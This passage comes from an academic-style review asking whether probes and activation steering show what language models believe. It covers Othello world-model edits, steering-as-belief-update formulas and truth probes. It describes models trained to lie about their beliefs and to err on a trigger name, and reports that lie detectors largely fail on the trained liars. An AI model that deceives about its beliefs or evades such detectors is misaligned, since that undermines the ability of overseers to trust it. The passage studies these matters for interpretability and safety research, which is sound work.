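Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require any internal representation. In decision theory, for example, a person who would rather receive a dollar if P is true than if Q is true counts as thinking P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because a model can't collect on a bet and its behaviour consists of text. This reason is weaker for a model that acts as an agent over a long task, since its choices give an observer more to interpret.

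On a dispositional account, a model's beliefs consist in how it would respond to possible inputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tests something close to this by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions worked well for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. No input produces an unreachable activation, so on this account it can't show anything about what the model believes. It also follows that if two truth probes agree on every text, no fact about the model's beliefs could be a reason to prefer one probe to the other.

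On a causal-role account, a belief is an internal state that evidence produces, that combines with other states, and that influences what the model does. In the earlier example, a model writes the same number into two coordinates. Text can't show which coordinate plays the role of a belief, but editing them separately shows that only the first does. However, the edit tests only what happens once the state exists, because it bypasses the process by which evidence in a text would normally produce that state.

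Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that nearly every theory explains belief through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have representations, but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. On their view, evidence from edited activations could provide only part of what is needed to show what a model believes.

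### Steering as a change of belief

A more direct argument that edited activations reveal beliefs comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic character. There are two ways to make the model answer in character. One can put N example answers in the prompt, or add a steering vector of strength m. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence for the character and steering as a change in the model's prior belief, which is its belief before seeing any evidence. The log-odds that the model answers in character are then

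b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b sets the starting odds, a is the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how the evidence accumulates. Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples before it is as likely as not to answer in character, because √36 = 6. With m = 1 it needs only 16.

The formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five characters. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

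Mishra and colleagues reply that no prompt produces the steered states, so there may be no series of examples that takes the model through the same internal states. They also cite their finding that adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones.

This reply counts against the idea that steering and examples work by the same internal mechanism. It counts less against the formula, which predicts answers and doesn't require the activations to match. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's belief in a character equals its probability of answering in character, which is close to treating belief as a disposition. Two different internal states can produce the same probability, so steering and examples could change the same disposition through different internal states.

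The theory itself also applies only within a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues note that very strong steering pushes activations outside the region where their model defines belief, and their predictions cover only the range where steering has a steady effect. They leave open whether belief takes some other form beyond that range. Activations on which closely correlated truth probes disagree decisively can be very far from natural ones, so even someone who accepts the belief-update view may not be able to apply it there.

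### The case for edited states and the case against

The strongest reason to take an unreachable state seriously is that it may activate the same mechanism as a rare input. Jermyn's example of a model triggered by the factors of a very large number shows how this could happen. An edit needn't reproduce the rare input's activation exactly, as long as it activates the mechanism and the later layers respond the same way.

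The strongest reason for doubt is that a belief must be about something, and the edited activation may not be. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what gives an internal state its content. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents a fact if it carried information about that fact at the end of the system's learning period. Other theories require that a process like evolution selected the state because it carried the information. In a language model, learning and selection both happen in training. An activation that never occurred in training has no such history, so on these theories it may not represent anything in particular.

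Harding's third condition raises a similar problem. A belief can be mistaken, but an activation can't be right or wrong if there is no statement for it to be about. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation. The movement shows how the muscle responds to a signal, not that the person meant to move it.

### A worked example: impossible Othello boards

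An experiment with the board game Othello tests both arguments. Players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Probes could use the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

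To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. They did this for 1,000 cases where the changed board could arise in a legal game and 1,000 where it couldn't.

| Changed board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
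|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each error figure is the average number of illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed. The edit worked at least as well on impossible boards, which supports the case for edited states. Li and colleagues optimised the edit to change the probe's reading and not the model's moves, so the search did not directly favour shortcuts to the right moves. A hidden pathway seems unlikely to produce the correct moves on so many different boards by accident, so the later layers seem to work out legal moves from the same information that the probe reads. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites several later studies that describe the same two steps, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. Those studies also found that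 linear probes can read the board, although Li and colleagues' own linear probes had error rates above 20%.

There is also some evidence against the idea that an unreachable state can show what a model believes. Li and colleagues closely examined one example in which they edited a square's colour, but the next layer restored the original. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. The moves in the game still implied the original board, so the model was processing conflicting information.

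Whether the edited model believes that the square is black depends on whether parts of an activation have content or only the whole activation does. The part that tracks this square indicated "black" in many ordinary games. If it keeps that meaning, the edited activation can represent an impossible board, just as a new sentence can combine familiar words. The predicted moves fit this view well. If only whole activations have content, the edited activation may have none. On a dispositional account, we can't learn from either answer what the model believes when it reads the actual game, because without the edit it predicts moves for the original board.

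The two rows of the table don't compare reachable activations with unreachable ones. An optimised edit almost surely produces an unreachable activation, even when the board is possible. The model can also process a list of moves that includes an illegal one, so some boards that are impossible in legal play might have a matching input.

In Othello, researchers can also check independently whether the model's response fits the edited state, because the rules determine the legal moves on any board, even an impossible one. No comparable rule determines what the model should do when truth probes disagree at an edited activation. Researchers could instead ask the model several questions whose answers depend on whether the statement is true. If an edit moves "Bats are blind" towards "true" on probe A only, the model might start to say that bats can't see fruit and don't react to light. Several consistent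 changes like these would be better evidence than a single changed answer that A measures something like a belief.

### Independent evidence of what a model knows

To judge any of these methods, researchers need cases where they know what the model knows. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The correct answers under Alice's name are evidence, independent of any probe, of what the model knows.

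Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output always match, as they do in Jayabahu's game. On Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between probes that follow Bob's errors and probes that follow the truth. When the researchers trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, an AUROC of about 0.79.

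One of their tasks shows why we need a separate test of whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Each question asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, but Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The model doesn't need the correct answer to imitate Bob, yet the best method still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions. The truth was therefore present in the activations even though the model may not have used it for Bob's answer, as with the reversed predictions in the story of the uncle. Alice's prompts show that the model can use this information, and editing it in the activations on Bob's prompts could show whether the model uses it there too.

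A model's written reasoning can also provide independent evidence. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. Their written reasoning revealed the hidden beliefs, and these beliefs carried over to new tasks. When prompts told models to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that the reasoning made visible. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

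When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the cause may be a poorly placed decision threshold rather than a hidden belief. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found this in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "YES" every time, although half the conclusions didn't follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.89. That difference was always large enough to produce a "YES". Raising the difference required for a "YES" increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to activations.

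The knowledge would have been concealed in a stronger sense if the probe had carried a signal and the output scores had not. If neither had, there would have been no sign of knowledge. In a test where the model had to track long paths through a grid, the output scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so neither gave much reason to think the model knew the answer.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models on three sets of questions. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was uncertain, and the two often contradicted each other confidently in only one set. On science questions, the larger model's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. Each was evidently better on some questions, so a disagreement needn't mean that one reveals the model's real belief and the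 other a lie. The same could be true when two truth probes disagree.

Another kind of evidence is behaviour that neither probe was trained to predict. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied probes trained on true and false statements to models' own answers. The probes' readings could differ from the truth but predicted whether a model would retract its answer. When two truth probes disagree about a model's answer, one could check which better predicts a retraction. That would be evidence about which probe tracks the model's own judgement, even if the other is more often correct.
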